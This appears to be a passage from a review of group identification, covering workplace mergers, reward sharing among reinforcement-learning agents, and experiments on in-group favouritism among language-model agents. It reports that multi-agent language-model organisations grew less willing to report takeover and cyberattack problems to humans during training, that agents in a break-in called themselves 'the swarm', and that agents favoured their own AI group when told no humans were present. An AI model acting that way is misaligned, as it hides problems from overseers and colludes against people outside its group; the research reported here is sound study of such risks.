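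The smaller partner in a merger has more reason to resist. Suppose a clinic with 40 staff merges with a hospital that employs 2,000. The hospital's managers announce that everyone now belongs to one organisation, which has the hospital's name, software and rules about patient records. In-group projection would lead the hospital's staff to see these as the normal way to run a health service. The clinic's staff could easily take "one organisation" as a polite way of saying that they have joined the hospital. If they then said in a survey that they did not identify with the merged organisation, the reason might be the loss of their old identity, but it might equally be longer journeys to work or the loss of a manager they liked.

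The King's Fund's *Conflict and collectivism*, a commentary on working across boundaries in health care, recommends that newly merged organisations promote a shared vision of better patient care, track progress towards it and keep key people in frequent contact. It advises against basing that vision on productivity or cost, which it considers less inspiring. This is sensible advice for a merger between a clinic and a hospital, because staff on both sides can value better care without giving up their idea of what a good nurse or doctor is. But the advice is based on experience and argument, not on a comparison of mergers that did and did not follow it.

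### Which comes first

Nearly all workplace findings could reflect reverse causation, because a survey that measures identification and cooperation at the same time cannot show which came first. A third factor, such as a competent manager, could also have produced both.

*Identification complexity and conflict* reports on a survey of 156 military personnel, conducted twice over four months while they worked with people from other functions. Conflict rose more among those who identified mainly with a single workplace group than among those who identified with two or three groups or only weakly with any group. Loyalty to several groups was therefore not the only pattern associated with a smaller rise in conflict.

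The study looked at how much conflict increased, so existing differences in conflict cannot easily explain its result. But people with one dominant loyalty might also have had jobs in which friction was more likely to grow. Conflict may also influence identification, since *Mind the identification gap* reports that people identified less with a multiteam system when there were negative relations within it.

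### A company made for an experiment

Researchers have to change identification themselves to find out whether it can cause cooperation between teams. In *The Effects of Multi-Level Group Identification on Intergroup Cooperation and Performance*, the accounting researchers Brown, Sprinkle and Way did this with an imaginary company. They recruited 216 people online and analysed the choices of 204. Each person belonged to a group of three in a company of three such groups, but never interacted with the other members.

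The researchers used written descriptions to vary how strongly participants identified with a company and a team. Half the participants read about Dynamatic, a company with an attractive culture and a good reputation. The rest read about Zenadrone, which had a colder description and a logo based on the toxic-waste symbol. Separately, half joined an appealing team called Proton and half joined a less appealing one called Nulliset. This produced all four combinations of stronger and weaker attachment, including stronger attachment to one group and weaker attachment to the other, which is rare in real workplaces.

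Participants turned strings of letters into numbers in four periods of four minutes. Each of the first eight strings in a period earned ten cents for the participant and ten cents for each teammate. For the rest of the period, participants chose between earning ten cents a string for themselves alone and earning five cents for themselves and five for each of the three members of another team. Helping therefore cost five cents a string and gave the other team 15 cents in total, so a participant should help if she valued each outsider's earnings at more than a third of her own.

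| Share of periods in which people helped another team | Weaker company identification | Stronger company identification |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker team identification | 13% | 17% |
| Stronger team identification | 29% | 38% |

People who read the more attractive team description helped other teams about twice as often, a clearly significant effect. The company description had a smaller effect that could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10), even though it changed company identification slightly more than the team description changed team identification.

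Brown and colleagues also conclude that the two identities strengthen each other, but their evidence does not show this. The standard test for such an interaction was not significant (p = 0.37). They base the conclusion on a second test, which checked whether cooperation rose across the four conditions in the pattern −2, −1, 1, 2. The same pattern would appear if the two effects only added up: the company description adds one step and the team description adds three, each regardless of the other.

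People who had chosen to help another team decoded more slowly, at 4.65 strings a minute compared with 5.73 for those working for themselves. However, each string they decoded was worth twice as much in total, so they still produced about 93 cents a minute rather than 57. The difference in speed was probably partly due to differences between the people who made each choice, because it was much smaller among the 49 participants who helped in some periods but not in others.

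The experiment largely removes the problem of reverse causation. Participants read the descriptions before making any choices, had no history with one another and could not expect a favour in return, since nobody learned of the help until the end. The descriptions must therefore have caused the difference in cooperation, but it is less certain that they did so through identification. The text about Proton described a well-run group that a person would be glad to join, and imagining a pleasant workplace might make people more generous to anyone. The researchers also measured identification only after the choices, and one of the statements they used to explain those choices was that the participant had helped another group because it belonged to the same company, which someone who had never helped could hardly agree with.

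The main limit on applying this result to real companies is that participants made their choice after they had finished working for their own team. They could then help only themselves or another team, so loyalty to their own team gave them no reason to refuse. In Wit and Kerr's nested dilemma, people could give to their own subgroup instead, and making the subgroups salient reduced what they gave to the whole group.

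## Simulations of learning agents rewarded as individuals, teams and a system

The researchers who invented Dynamatic could change what people read about it but could not directly set how much people cared about it. In a simulation, researchers can set exactly how much each individual gains when its team or the whole system does well, while keeping everything else the same.

The individuals in these simulations are *agents*, programs that learn through *reinforcement learning*. An agent takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. An agent rewarded only for the apples it picks will therefore not learn to do a job that only helps others pick more. The usual remedy is to give each agent a share of the others' rewards, so that its own reward also rises when its actions help the group.

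### The credo model

*Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022) defines a team as a set of agents bound together by shared reward. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, relaxed this by letting agents keep some interests of their own. They drew partly on research on multiteam systems, whose members may have to balance their own goals against those of their team and the system. An agent's *credo* is a set of three weights that add up to 1:

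reward = ψ × own reward + φ × team average + ω × system average.

The team and system averages both include the agent's own reward. Suppose six agents form three teams of two, and one agent picks an apple worth 1 while the others earn nothing. The average reward is 1/2 for its team and 1/6 for the system. With weights of 0.2 on itself, 0.6 on its team and 0.2 on the system, the picker receives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.03, or 0.53. Its teammate receives 0.33 and each of the other four receives 0.03. Before rounding, the six shares add up to 1, so the weights redistribute the reward without changing its total.

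| Weights (self, team, system) | Agent that picks the apple | Its teammate | Each of the 4 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Radke and colleagues call agents with all their weight in one place self-focused, team-focused or system-focused.

### Cooperation with other teams

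They first tried the model in a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that cooperates pays a cost c and gives its partner a larger benefit b. The chance that the partner is a teammate is ν (nu). By Radke and colleagues' calculation, an agent does better by cooperating when

φ(ν − 2c/(b + c)) + ω(b − c)/2 ≥ ψc.

The system term always favours cooperation, because cooperating produces more than the cooperator gives up, but the team term favours it only if the agent meets teammates often enough.

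With b = 5 and c = 1, the condition for a team-focused agent to cooperate reduces to ν ≥ 1/3, so at ν = 0.2 it should defect. Cooperating with a teammate raises the pair's average by 2, while cooperating with an outsider brings a loss of 1. The expected result of cooperating is therefore 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4.

Radke and colleagues then trained 25 agents, in five teams of five, under these conditions. Self-focused agents quickly learned to defect against everyone, and system-focused agents learned to cooperate with everyone. Team-focused agents learned to cooperate with their teammates, and nearly all also learned to cooperate with other teams, even though they shared no reward with them. Across nine combinations of costs and meeting chances, the condition predicted that team-focused agents would defect in eight, but they learned to cooperate in five.

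Radke and colleagues hypothesize that sharing made the reward for each action less variable and that meetings with teammates gave strong positive feedback for cooperating.

This result is less surprising than the condition suggests, because the condition assumes that an agent bears the full loss from helping an outsider, while the reward formula splits that loss among its team. In a team of five, cooperating with an outsider lowers the agent's reward by 0.2, and cooperating with a teammate raises it by 0.8. Since agents met about four outsiders for every teammate, these effects cancel out, and an agent that couldn't tell teammates from outsiders would have no reason to prefer either action.

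The trained agents could tell teammates from outsiders because they saw which team each partner belonged to. They would have earned the most reward by cooperating only with teammates. But each agent used one neural network for all its partners, so learning to cooperate with teammates may have led it to cooperate with outsiders too, which reduced its reward only slightly. This would resemble Yamagishi's idea that people cooperate out of habit even in situations where it no longer benefits them.

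The condition is also unreliable for agents with mixed weights, because Radke and colleagues divided only the team term by (b + c)/2 when deriving it. For example, an agent might put a weight of 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on its team, and meet teammates half the time. The published condition compares 0.13 with 0.2 and predicts defection. With the error corrected, the comparison is 0.4 with 0.2, and the agent should cooperate.

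### Too many cleaners

A more demanding test was *Cleanup*, a game in which agents move around a grid with an orchard and a river. An agent earns 1 for each apple it picks and nothing for cleaning the river. Apples grow faster when the river is cleaner and stop growing when waste covers 40 per cent of it. Each agent earns most by picking apples while others clean, but if no one cleans, the apples run out.

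Radke and colleagues trained six agents in three teams of two, running each of 21 combinations of weights eight times. The table gives the average reward per agent in a 1,000-step episode.

| Weights (self, team, system) | Average reward | What agents typically did |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 230.3 | Four cleaned and two picked |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 305.5 | Two cleaned and four picked |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 299.4 | Two cleaned and four picked |
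| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 249.8 | Fewer than two cleaned full time |

Self-focused agents did worst. But agents that shared everything with the whole system earned less than both agents with 20 per cent self-interest and agents that shared mostly with one teammate.

This happened because the system-focused agents had trouble learning which job was more useful. Only their reward equalled the group's average, so if agents learned perfectly, no other weights could produce more apples. But a system-focused cleaner received a sixth of every apple the two pickers collected, and would have received the same sixth of an apple it picked itself, so it had little evidence that a third picker would be more useful than a fourth cleaner. With 20 per cent self-interest, an agent received 0.33 for an apple of its own and 0.13 for anyone else's, which was enough to draw two more agents into the orchard. Computer scientists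 call the difficulty of working out which action earned a reward the *credit assignment problem*.

Teams helped in a different way, by dividing the work. When agents put 80 per cent of their weight on the team's reward, two of the three teams split into a cleaner and a picker, and the cleaner's share of its teammate's apples was large enough to keep it at the river. At 60 per cent, only one team did this, and an agent on another team tried to pick apples while relying on the first team's cleaner.

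The descriptions of what each agent did come from single runs that Radke and colleagues considered typical. In the run where agents put 20 per cent of the weight on self-interest and 80 per cent on the system, four pickers collected about 600 apples each, an average of 400 across all agents. The reported average is 305.5, so agents probably collected fewer apples in other runs.

The result resembles Porck and colleagues' finding about identification with a whole system, but they attributed their finding to mental tiredness, which these agents don't have. The Cleanup result isn't evidence that people cooperate better when a fifth of their motivation is selfish.

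### How many should share

If credit assignment is the problem, it should get worse as more agents share a reward. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding teammates has two opposing effects. It makes useful work that earns no direct reward easier to learn, because an agent with several teammates in the orchard is more likely to receive a share of the reward for an apple while it is cleaning. But it also makes each agent's reward depend less on its own actions. Radke, Larson and colleagues prove that as a team grows without limit, a member's reward approaches the average for the environment whatever the member does, so in the limit the reward gives it no information about its own choices.

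In the simplest test, agents had to visit one place to switch on a reward and another to collect it. A single agent earned 25 per cent of the best possible reward and a pair earned 67 per cent, but larger teams brought diminishing returns. In Cleanup, populations of two and four did best. With six agents, three became cleaners, and two of them cleaned the same stretch of river.

Each of these populations was a single team, so the experiments don't compare ways of dividing a large population. They do suggest why small teams might help within a larger system. Two agents that share apples can learn from the result which of them should clean, but in a group of 100, the effect of one agent changing jobs is hard to detect.

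### Agents that adjust their own weights

A designer rarely knows the best weights in advance. In *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, Radke and Tilbury (2023) proposed letting agents find them. Each agent has two parts that learn at different speeds. One controls how the agent moves, cleans and picks apples. The other changes the agent's weights in steps of 0.2 after every 96 episodes and learns from the reward that follows.

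Radke and Tilbury's six agents started out fully system-focused in Cleanup. Agents that could adjust their weights ended with an average reward of about 320, compared with 264 for agents that stayed system-focused. The adjusting agents earned slightly less than agents with all their weight fixed on the team. In the one run described in detail, three agents cleaned and three picked until about halfway through, when a cleaner switched to picking.

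This was a preliminary test with four runs of each version. It only broadly confirms the original result, because system-focused agents had previously split into four cleaners and two pickers, but here they split evenly. Radke and Tilbury had moved to a newer version of the training software, which made the agents learn more gradually.

Letting agents choose their own weights may also bring the social dilemma back in another form. In this version, an agent puts a share of its apples into a common pool according to its weight on the system, and draws from the pool in proportion to that weight. If all six agents put everything in and three of them pick one apple each, every agent receives 0.5. If a picker then keeps a fifth of its apple, its own reward rises to 0.59. A cleaner that makes the same change drops to 0.41, because it has no apples to keep and draws less from the pool. Pickers thus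 gain by sharing less, and if they all did so, cleaning would no longer be rewarded. This did not happen in the simulations, but Radke and Tilbury started the agents only from full sharing, and a longer run or a more selfish start could turn out differently.

### Later tests of partial sharing

Later work has confirmed that full reward sharing can be worse than partial sharing, depending on the task. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested nine games without teams. They varied the weight of other agents' rewards relative to an agent's own, from 0 (no sharing) to 1 (full sharing).

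| Average return when others' reward counts for | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Guo and colleagues' version of Cleanup gave its best results at 0.5. On the same scale, Radke and colleagues' agents with 20 per cent self-interest and 80 per cent on the system are at 0.4, so the two studies agree quite well. Full sharing did best in Harvest, where agents have to leave some apples so that more can grow, and in Gift Refinement, where tokens gain value when one agent gives them to another. Guo and colleagues suggest that the temptation to free-ride is especially strong in Gift Refinement, so the harm from even a little self-interest may outweigh the benefit of clearer feedback.

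A designer therefore has to let agents keep enough of their own reward to learn from it, but not so much that they do better by defecting. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) defines this upper limit as a game's *self-interest level*, the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma with b = 5 and c = 1, it is 5/6. A player who keeps that share loses 5/6 by cooperating and gets back a sixth of the partner's gain of 5, which is also 5/6. If the players keep any more, they do better by defecting.

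In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) trained seven agents in Cleanup. When all seven maximised the total number of apples, only two learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing. The group collected about 40 apples per episode. When the agents instead maximised the sum of the logarithms of their expected rewards, doubling a small reward counted for as much as doubling a large one. The group's harvest rose to about 120 apples, and the agents shared in it fairly equally.

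Under this fairer goal, too, complete altruism gave the worst result of the settings they tried, and an altruism weight of 0.7 gave the best. Training lasted only about 300,000 steps, compared with 160 million in Radke and colleagues' experiments, so some of these agents may not have had time to learn. The study adds a reason to look beyond the average. Agents that share all their reward receive equal rewards by definition, even if two of them do all the harvesting.

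### Shared reward for language models

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) provide the main counterexample in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a large language model to work as an organisation, with one copy as chief executive and up to eight others as specialists it could hire. Every copy learned from a single collective reward, with no attempt to work out each copy's contribution, so in credo terms all the weight was on the system.

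The organisations' average score on 16 tests not used in training still rose, from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. They also divided their work differently. The share of opening plans that only gave each agent a component to build fell from 71 to 36 per cent, while the share that separated building, testing and reviewing rose from 22 to 49 per cent.

Full sharing may have worked here because these agents had much less to discover. The language model had presumably learned something about what a tester does before this training began, whereas Cleanup agents start by moving at random. All the copies also learned as one model, and Zarov and colleagues compared 16 attempts at each task, which makes it easier to tell good teamwork from luck. They did not train a version with partial sharing, which might have done better still. They also penalised organisations that hired fewer agents than allowed, so the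 model did not learn the value of having colleagues entirely on its own.

Training also had a side effect that bears on group loyalty. In safety tests, the agents almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves, but in two of the three scenarios, one involving a takeover and the other a cyberattack, they became less likely to report problems to humans as training went on. Zarov and colleagues suspect the decline occurred because training never rewarded reporting to anyone outside the organisation, but they have not isolated the cause. The "system" in a reward formula includes only those whose outcomes the designer counts, so people outside it are in the position of the other subgroup in a nested dilemma.

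Rewards can also be combined without averaging. *s³* (2026) describes language-model teams that earn a reward if at least one member finds the correct answer, with a deduction of up to a quarter for the amount of text the team produces. Adding up the members' scores would reward larger teams just for their size. Averaging them would encourage every member to solve the problem alone and then argue for a consensus. If one of four agents has the answer, the average is 0.25, and it rises to 1 when the other three find it too, although the team has learned nothing new. A second apple, by contrast, is worth as much as the first, so the team average in the credo model is better suited to work whose results add up than to a search for one answer.

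### Reward weights and human salience

The credo weights resemble the weights on group outcomes in goal transformation, but they are a poor model of salience. In the original experiments, Radke and colleagues gave every agent the same weights and fixed them before training. In people, salience can shift within minutes, and Kramer and Brewer changed students' choices by shifting it while keeping their payoffs the same.

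Self-tuning agents come only slightly closer. Their weights change, but only over many episodes and in response to how much reward they have been earning.

Two papers propose agents that would be more like people in this respect, but neither reports experimental results. In *Towards Social Identity in Socio-Cognitive Agents*, Rato, Mascarenhas and Prada (2020) propose an agent that interprets its social surroundings, including which groups the others belong to, and then activates the knowledge and behaviour that fit. In *Agents Incorporating Identity and Dynamic Teams in Social Dilemmas*, Tilbury and Hoey (2022) plan a version of Cleanup in which agents have a hidden talent for cleaning or picking, discover it as they play, and can join or leave teams.

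A closer parallel to Kramer and Brewer's experiment would need agents whose weights depend on a cue, such as the arrival of a rival team. Researchers could then change the cue after training, keep the payoffs the same, and see whether the agents helped a different group.

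## Experiments on which group language-model agents favour

A language-model agent can change its behaviour in response to one sentence, whereas the learning agents in Cleanup needed many episodes to adapt to a new reward. Researchers can therefore make a group salient to a language-model agent much as Kramer and Brewer did with their students. They state the agent's group in its *prompt*, the text a model receives before it responds, and observe whom the agent helps or whose claims it accepts.

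Some researchers run these experiments to study people, because simulated societies are inexpensive and can include conflicts that would be unethical to start among humans. Others run them because companies now use many agents together, and an agent that accepts information from its own group and ignores everyone else could spread mistakes.

If these agents behave like people, they may simply be imitating what people write. Language models learn by predicting text, and people often praise their own side and disparage others. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) found this bias in all four of the large, commonly used training datasets it examined. In 44 models, favouritism towards "us" matched the human average. Tech Policy Press' *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias* describes a more direct test, in which further training on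 partisan text made models about five times more hostile towards an out-group.

### Labels, costs and shared history

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Each simulated society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and its log recorded what it had given and received. Chen then had each agent make one-off decisions, with the group labels shown or hidden and the log included or left out. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the in-group member minus those given to the outsider, so an 8–2 split counted as 6.

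In one version, agents could not keep any points, like the boys in the original minimal group experiments. A group label alone produced more than 3 points of favouritism on 12 of the 15 OpenAI models. When Chen let agents keep points, the median label effect on those models fell from about 6 points to about 2. Shared history then had the largest effect, adding about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 models. On 13 models, its effect extended to newcomers who had a group's label but had not yet interacted with anyone.

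| Model | Label alone, agents can't keep points | Label alone, agents can keep points | Added by ten rounds of history, agents can keep points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| o3 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

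Chen concludes that the label effect is large mostly because agents lose nothing by giving. But the effect shrinks when agents can keep points partly because they then have fewer left to divide. In one test of the prompt, agents kept about four of their ten points and gave their own group about 2.6 more than the other group. If they gave away the other six, their own group got about 4.3 and the other about 1.7, so 72 per cent of what they gave went to their own group. When agents give away all ten, a gap of 6 points means that 80 per cent goes to their own group. The label may therefore have affected how agents divided their gifts almost as much when they kept some points as when they gave them all away.

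The same problem affects the history result. Agents without a log kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points, while agents with one kept at most 2.8 on nearly all models. Because agents with a log gave more away, they could show more favouritism in points while dividing their gifts in the same proportions as agents without one.

The human participants studied by the economists Chen and Li also showed less favouritism once their own earnings were at stake, so sensitivity to cost does not distinguish these agents from people.

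### Scripted histories

Chen's best evidence comes from logs written for the experiment rather than produced by the agents. In one log, each group favoured itself. In another, everyone split evenly, and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In a fourth, each group favoured itself, but the insider the agent had to judge had been stingy towards it and the outsider had been generous. The table shows favouritism in points, with the labels hidden.

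| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Favouritism nearly vanished on every model when the log contained even splits, and it reversed on all 18 when the agent's own group had favoured the other group. The arithmetic problem cannot explain this reversal, because keeping fewer points cannot turn a preference for one group into a preference for the other. The reversal also does not seem to be copied from what people write about groups, since people in those texts usually favour their own.

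Chen calls this conformity to the behaviour an agent has observed. Reciprocity could explain some of it, because an agent whose own group favours the other side probably also receives less from its own group. The fourth script suggests that reciprocity matters, since agents on the 11 stronger OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider over the stingy insider, against the pattern set by both groups. But reciprocity can't be the whole explanation, because most models still showed strong favouritism when the log contained only gifts the agent itself had given.

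GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided points evenly in the live rounds. Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies, so its societies never developed a history of favouritism to copy. Yet it showed 5.6 points of favouritism when Chen gave it a log in which each group favoured itself. Most of this came from seeing what others did, since favouritism was 5.0 points when the log left out Astra's own gifts and 0.2 when it showed only those gifts. Sonnet 5.5 was similar. Opus 5.5 hardly copied favouritism towards its own group, but it did copy generosity towards the other group. Agents that treat everyone fairly among themselves may therefore behave differently when they join a group with a biased history.

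The history effect also depended on the wording of the prompt. Chen tried four versions, and the effect varied by more than 2 points on eight of the 15 OpenAI models. On gpt-4.1-mini, rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the effect from 3.8 points to about zero. The effect stayed above 2 points under every wording on nine stronger models, so Chen makes the strong claim about history only for those.

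Another of Chen's tests challenges earlier evidence for a lasting group bias. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) had agents from six model families interact over 500 turns and varied whether they could see group labels. Trust within groups reinforced itself. In Chen's test, the favouritism that continued after the labels were hidden came from agents recognising individuals whose groups they remembered, not from an attachment that no longer needed the labels. When Chen also gave the people being judged new names, this favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of 15 models.

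### Believing similar peers

Agents also have to decide whose information to trust. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, gave each agent a persona, such as a 35-year-old software engineer. The agent answered a multiple-choice question alone, then answered again after seeing one answer from a peer with a similar persona and one from a peer with a less similar persona. The table gives GPT-4o's final accuracy on a set of difficult exam questions.

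| Peers' answers | Peers almost equally similar to the agent | One peer nearly identical, the other unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 60.5% | 52.8% |
| Only the less similar peer right | 71.9% | 58.0% |
| Only the more similar peer right | 72.9% | 87.0% |

When the peers differed most, a correct answer from the nearly identical peer raised accuracy by 34 percentage points, while one from the unrelated peer raised it by 5. The bias almost disappeared when the researchers hid the peers' personas. It was generally stronger in subjects where GPT-4o was less accurate (a correlation of −0.70 across 57 subjects). Telling agents to ignore similarity and judge only whether an answer was correct reduced the bias more than either of two longer procedures did.

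Agents may favour similar peers for reasons other than loyalty. An agent told to play a software engineer may treat a nearly identical engineer's answer as a clue to what its own character would say. Personas can also indicate expertise. In one of the study's examples, the similar peer is a data scientist and the other is an artist.

Arbitrary labels avoid both problems. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, used them with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. After a model had answered a question correctly alone, it saw seven peers give the same wrong answer. The table shows how often models switched to that answer, alongside the rates the researchers cite from a 1990 experiment with people.

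| Peers who gave the wrong answer | Models, answer only | Models, reasoning first | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 13.3% | 6.7% | 32% |
| Same group | 16.4% | 8.0% | 58% |
| Other group | 4.2% | 4.8% | 8% |

Calling the models Blue or Green changed whom they believed, mostly by making them discount the other group. The effect was much smaller when the models reasoned before answering. Lei and colleagues told their agents not to show any reasoning, so the bias they found might also shrink in agents that reason first.

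### Humans as the other group

An agent could also treat AI agents as its own group and humans as the other. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, using 64 gpt-4o-mini agents cast as school students. As in Tajfel's experiments, each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others. Option 7 split the points equally, and lower-numbered options favoured the agent's own group.

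In the matrix where each point given to one recipient took a point from the other, agents' average choice was 4.2 when one recipient was an insider and the other an outsider, and between 6.8 and 6.9 when both belonged to the same group. When the researchers said that everyone in the other group was human, the average choice between an insider and an outsider was 6.7, so the favouritism disappeared. It partly returned when agents received a notice that the study involved no real humans, and the average was 6.4. After the researchers repeatedly added doubts about the humans to the agents' memories, the average fell to 3.1.

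Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to treat humans fairly, but applies this rule only when it believes that a human is present. The results fit that explanation, but the agents could not keep points, the condition in which Chen found the largest label effects. The prompt also told agents that their own outcome depended on how others allocated points to them. Yamagishi's theory predicts favouritism in that situation even without loyalty, because an agent might expect more back from its own group.

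Soffer and colleagues found a similar exception for humans in their answer-only tests. Their models adopted a wrong answer 17.4 per cent of the time when all the peers were AI assistants and 11.8 per cent when all were human. The rate with human peers did not differ significantly from the 13.3 per cent with unlabelled peers. Training may have taught the models to take human opinions seriously, or the models may have treated unlabelled participants as human.

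### Threats in a simulated town

Wang's agents could affect others only by allocating points. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) let 25 agents plan their days, meet and talk in a virtual town for three simulated days. They divided the agents into two arbitrary groups and kept adding statements to what the agents perceived and remembered. Some statements described a *realistic threat* to safety or resources, such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B", and others described a *symbolic threat* to values and traditions.

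Realistic threat increased hostile actions more than symbolic threat did, with coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16 in the researchers' statistical model. If the model codes each threat as present or absent, these coefficients correspond to about 39 and 17 per cent more hostile actions. Adding symbolic threat to realistic threat made almost no difference. Symbolic threat raised hostility almost entirely by increasing in-group bias, while realistic threat also had a direct effect.

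This pattern is consistent with Sherif's emphasis on material conflict, but the researchers told the agents that they felt threatened, so the experiment could not show whether competition would have produced that feeling. It showed how a model continues a story about people who already feel threatened. Abdurahman and colleagues also chose Mistral models because popular models such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility, so the town is poor evidence of how those popular models would behave.

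The study's analysis of the model's internal activity may prove more useful. The researchers found separate patterns for the two kinds of threat and for hostility. When they strengthened the hostility pattern, the rated hostility of the model's responses rose from 1.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Researchers could use the same method to look for a pattern that represents group membership.

### Simulated Democrats and Republicans

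Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, deliberately imitated people using *base models*, which are trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Each simulated person had a long invented life story and matched a real participant in an earlier American study as closely as possible on traits such as age and political party.

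In a dictator game from 2019, real participants gave members of their own party an average of 2.40 units of money more than members of the other party, and simulated participants gave 2.38 more. For a 2014 study, the real gap was 0.67 and the simulated gap was 0.72. This accuracy depended on stating the year and filtering out answers that did not fit the character. Without these steps, the simulated gaps were 1.14 and 0.33. The researchers already knew the human results, so predicting the results of a study not yet run would be a harder test.

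Moon and colleagues also used the simulation to investigate why the gap was larger in 2019. Switching from the 2014 instructions to the 2019 ones increased the simulated gap by 1.18, while changing the year increased it by only 0.40. The 2019 instructions ended with a reminder, in bold type, of the partner's party, which may have made that identity more salient. So far the evidence for this explanation comes only from simulated people, but researchers could easily test it by giving both sets of instructions to real people.

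The same model favoured Democrats when it continued a Democrat's story and Republicans when it continued a Republican's, so its preference here depended on the character and was not fixed in the model.

### Identification or conformity

None of these experiments shows that language-model agents have a social identity in Tajfel and Turner's sense. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models strongly favour themselves, but preferring oneself is different from counting a group as part of oneself.

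Chen argues that the agents conform to group norms rather than identify with the group, but the two explanations overlap. According to self-categorization theory, people who identify with a group take its norms as their own. A person who identified with a group known for generosity to outsiders might therefore favour outsiders, as Chen's agents did. Chen also found that after members of an agent's own group had mistreated it, a public reprimand from the rest of the group did more than an apology to restore the agent's stated identification in 14 of 15 models. A conforming agent might take the reprimand as evidence of the group's norm, but a person who cared about belonging would probably welcome it too.

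Agents' answers often differ from their behaviour, so asking them which group they favour does not settle the question. When the other group persecuted them, gpt-4.1 agents never said they would leave their group, yet all of them paid to leave when Chen gave them the option. After Chen moved gpt-5.6-terra agents to a new group, they usually said they preferred the old one but favoured strangers from the new one.

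Agents sometimes form a group even when no researcher has labelled them as one. Soffer and colleagues note that OpenAI agents involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, called themselves "the swarm" and "the collective". This shows that agents can adopt a group name and pressure one another to conform, though they could have picked up the name from one another's messages.

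A better test would show the same log to agents in different groups, for example one in which the Blue group always splits points evenly and the Gold group always favours itself. An agent that copies whatever it sees should behave the same way whether it is Blue, Gold or an outsider, while one that follows its own group should split evenly if it is Blue and favour its group if it is Gold. The log should record only dealings between other agents, so that the agent has no favours to return. Soffer and colleagues' results make it plausible that agents would follow their own group, since a label alone changed whose answers their models copied.

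Even that outcome would not show that the agent cared about its group. To test this, researchers could use a nested dilemma with no history, in which nobody could identify the giver or return a favour, and change only whether the prompt emphasised the agent itself, its subgroup or the whole group. Goal transformation predicts that the agent would favour whichever of these the prompt emphasised, as Wit and Kerr's participants did. An agent acting out a familiar story might do the same, so the researchers would also need to vary the wording and examine the model's internal workings. If a single internal pattern affected both whom an agent helped and whom it believed, in tasks unlike those used to find the pattern, that would be the best evidence yet of something that works like a social identity.

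## Language-model agents working on a shared task

An agent that divides points or answers a question acts alone, but companies often need several agents to agree on something, such as which version of a program to release. These agents increasingly run on models from different developers, and an agent may learn which model another agent runs on from its name or a message header. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether this information affects how well a mixed group cooperates.

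### Two games that need only a common decision

The groups had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five model families, such as Gemma and Qwen. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote and a short message to two other agents of its choice.

In Leader Election, the agents had 20 rounds to elect one of themselves with at least three quarters of the votes. In Exclusion, they voted on whom to remove, and each removal needed about two thirds of the votes. They succeeded if they reduced the group to the size of its smallest original family before time ran out. No agent earned anything by supporting its own family in either game.

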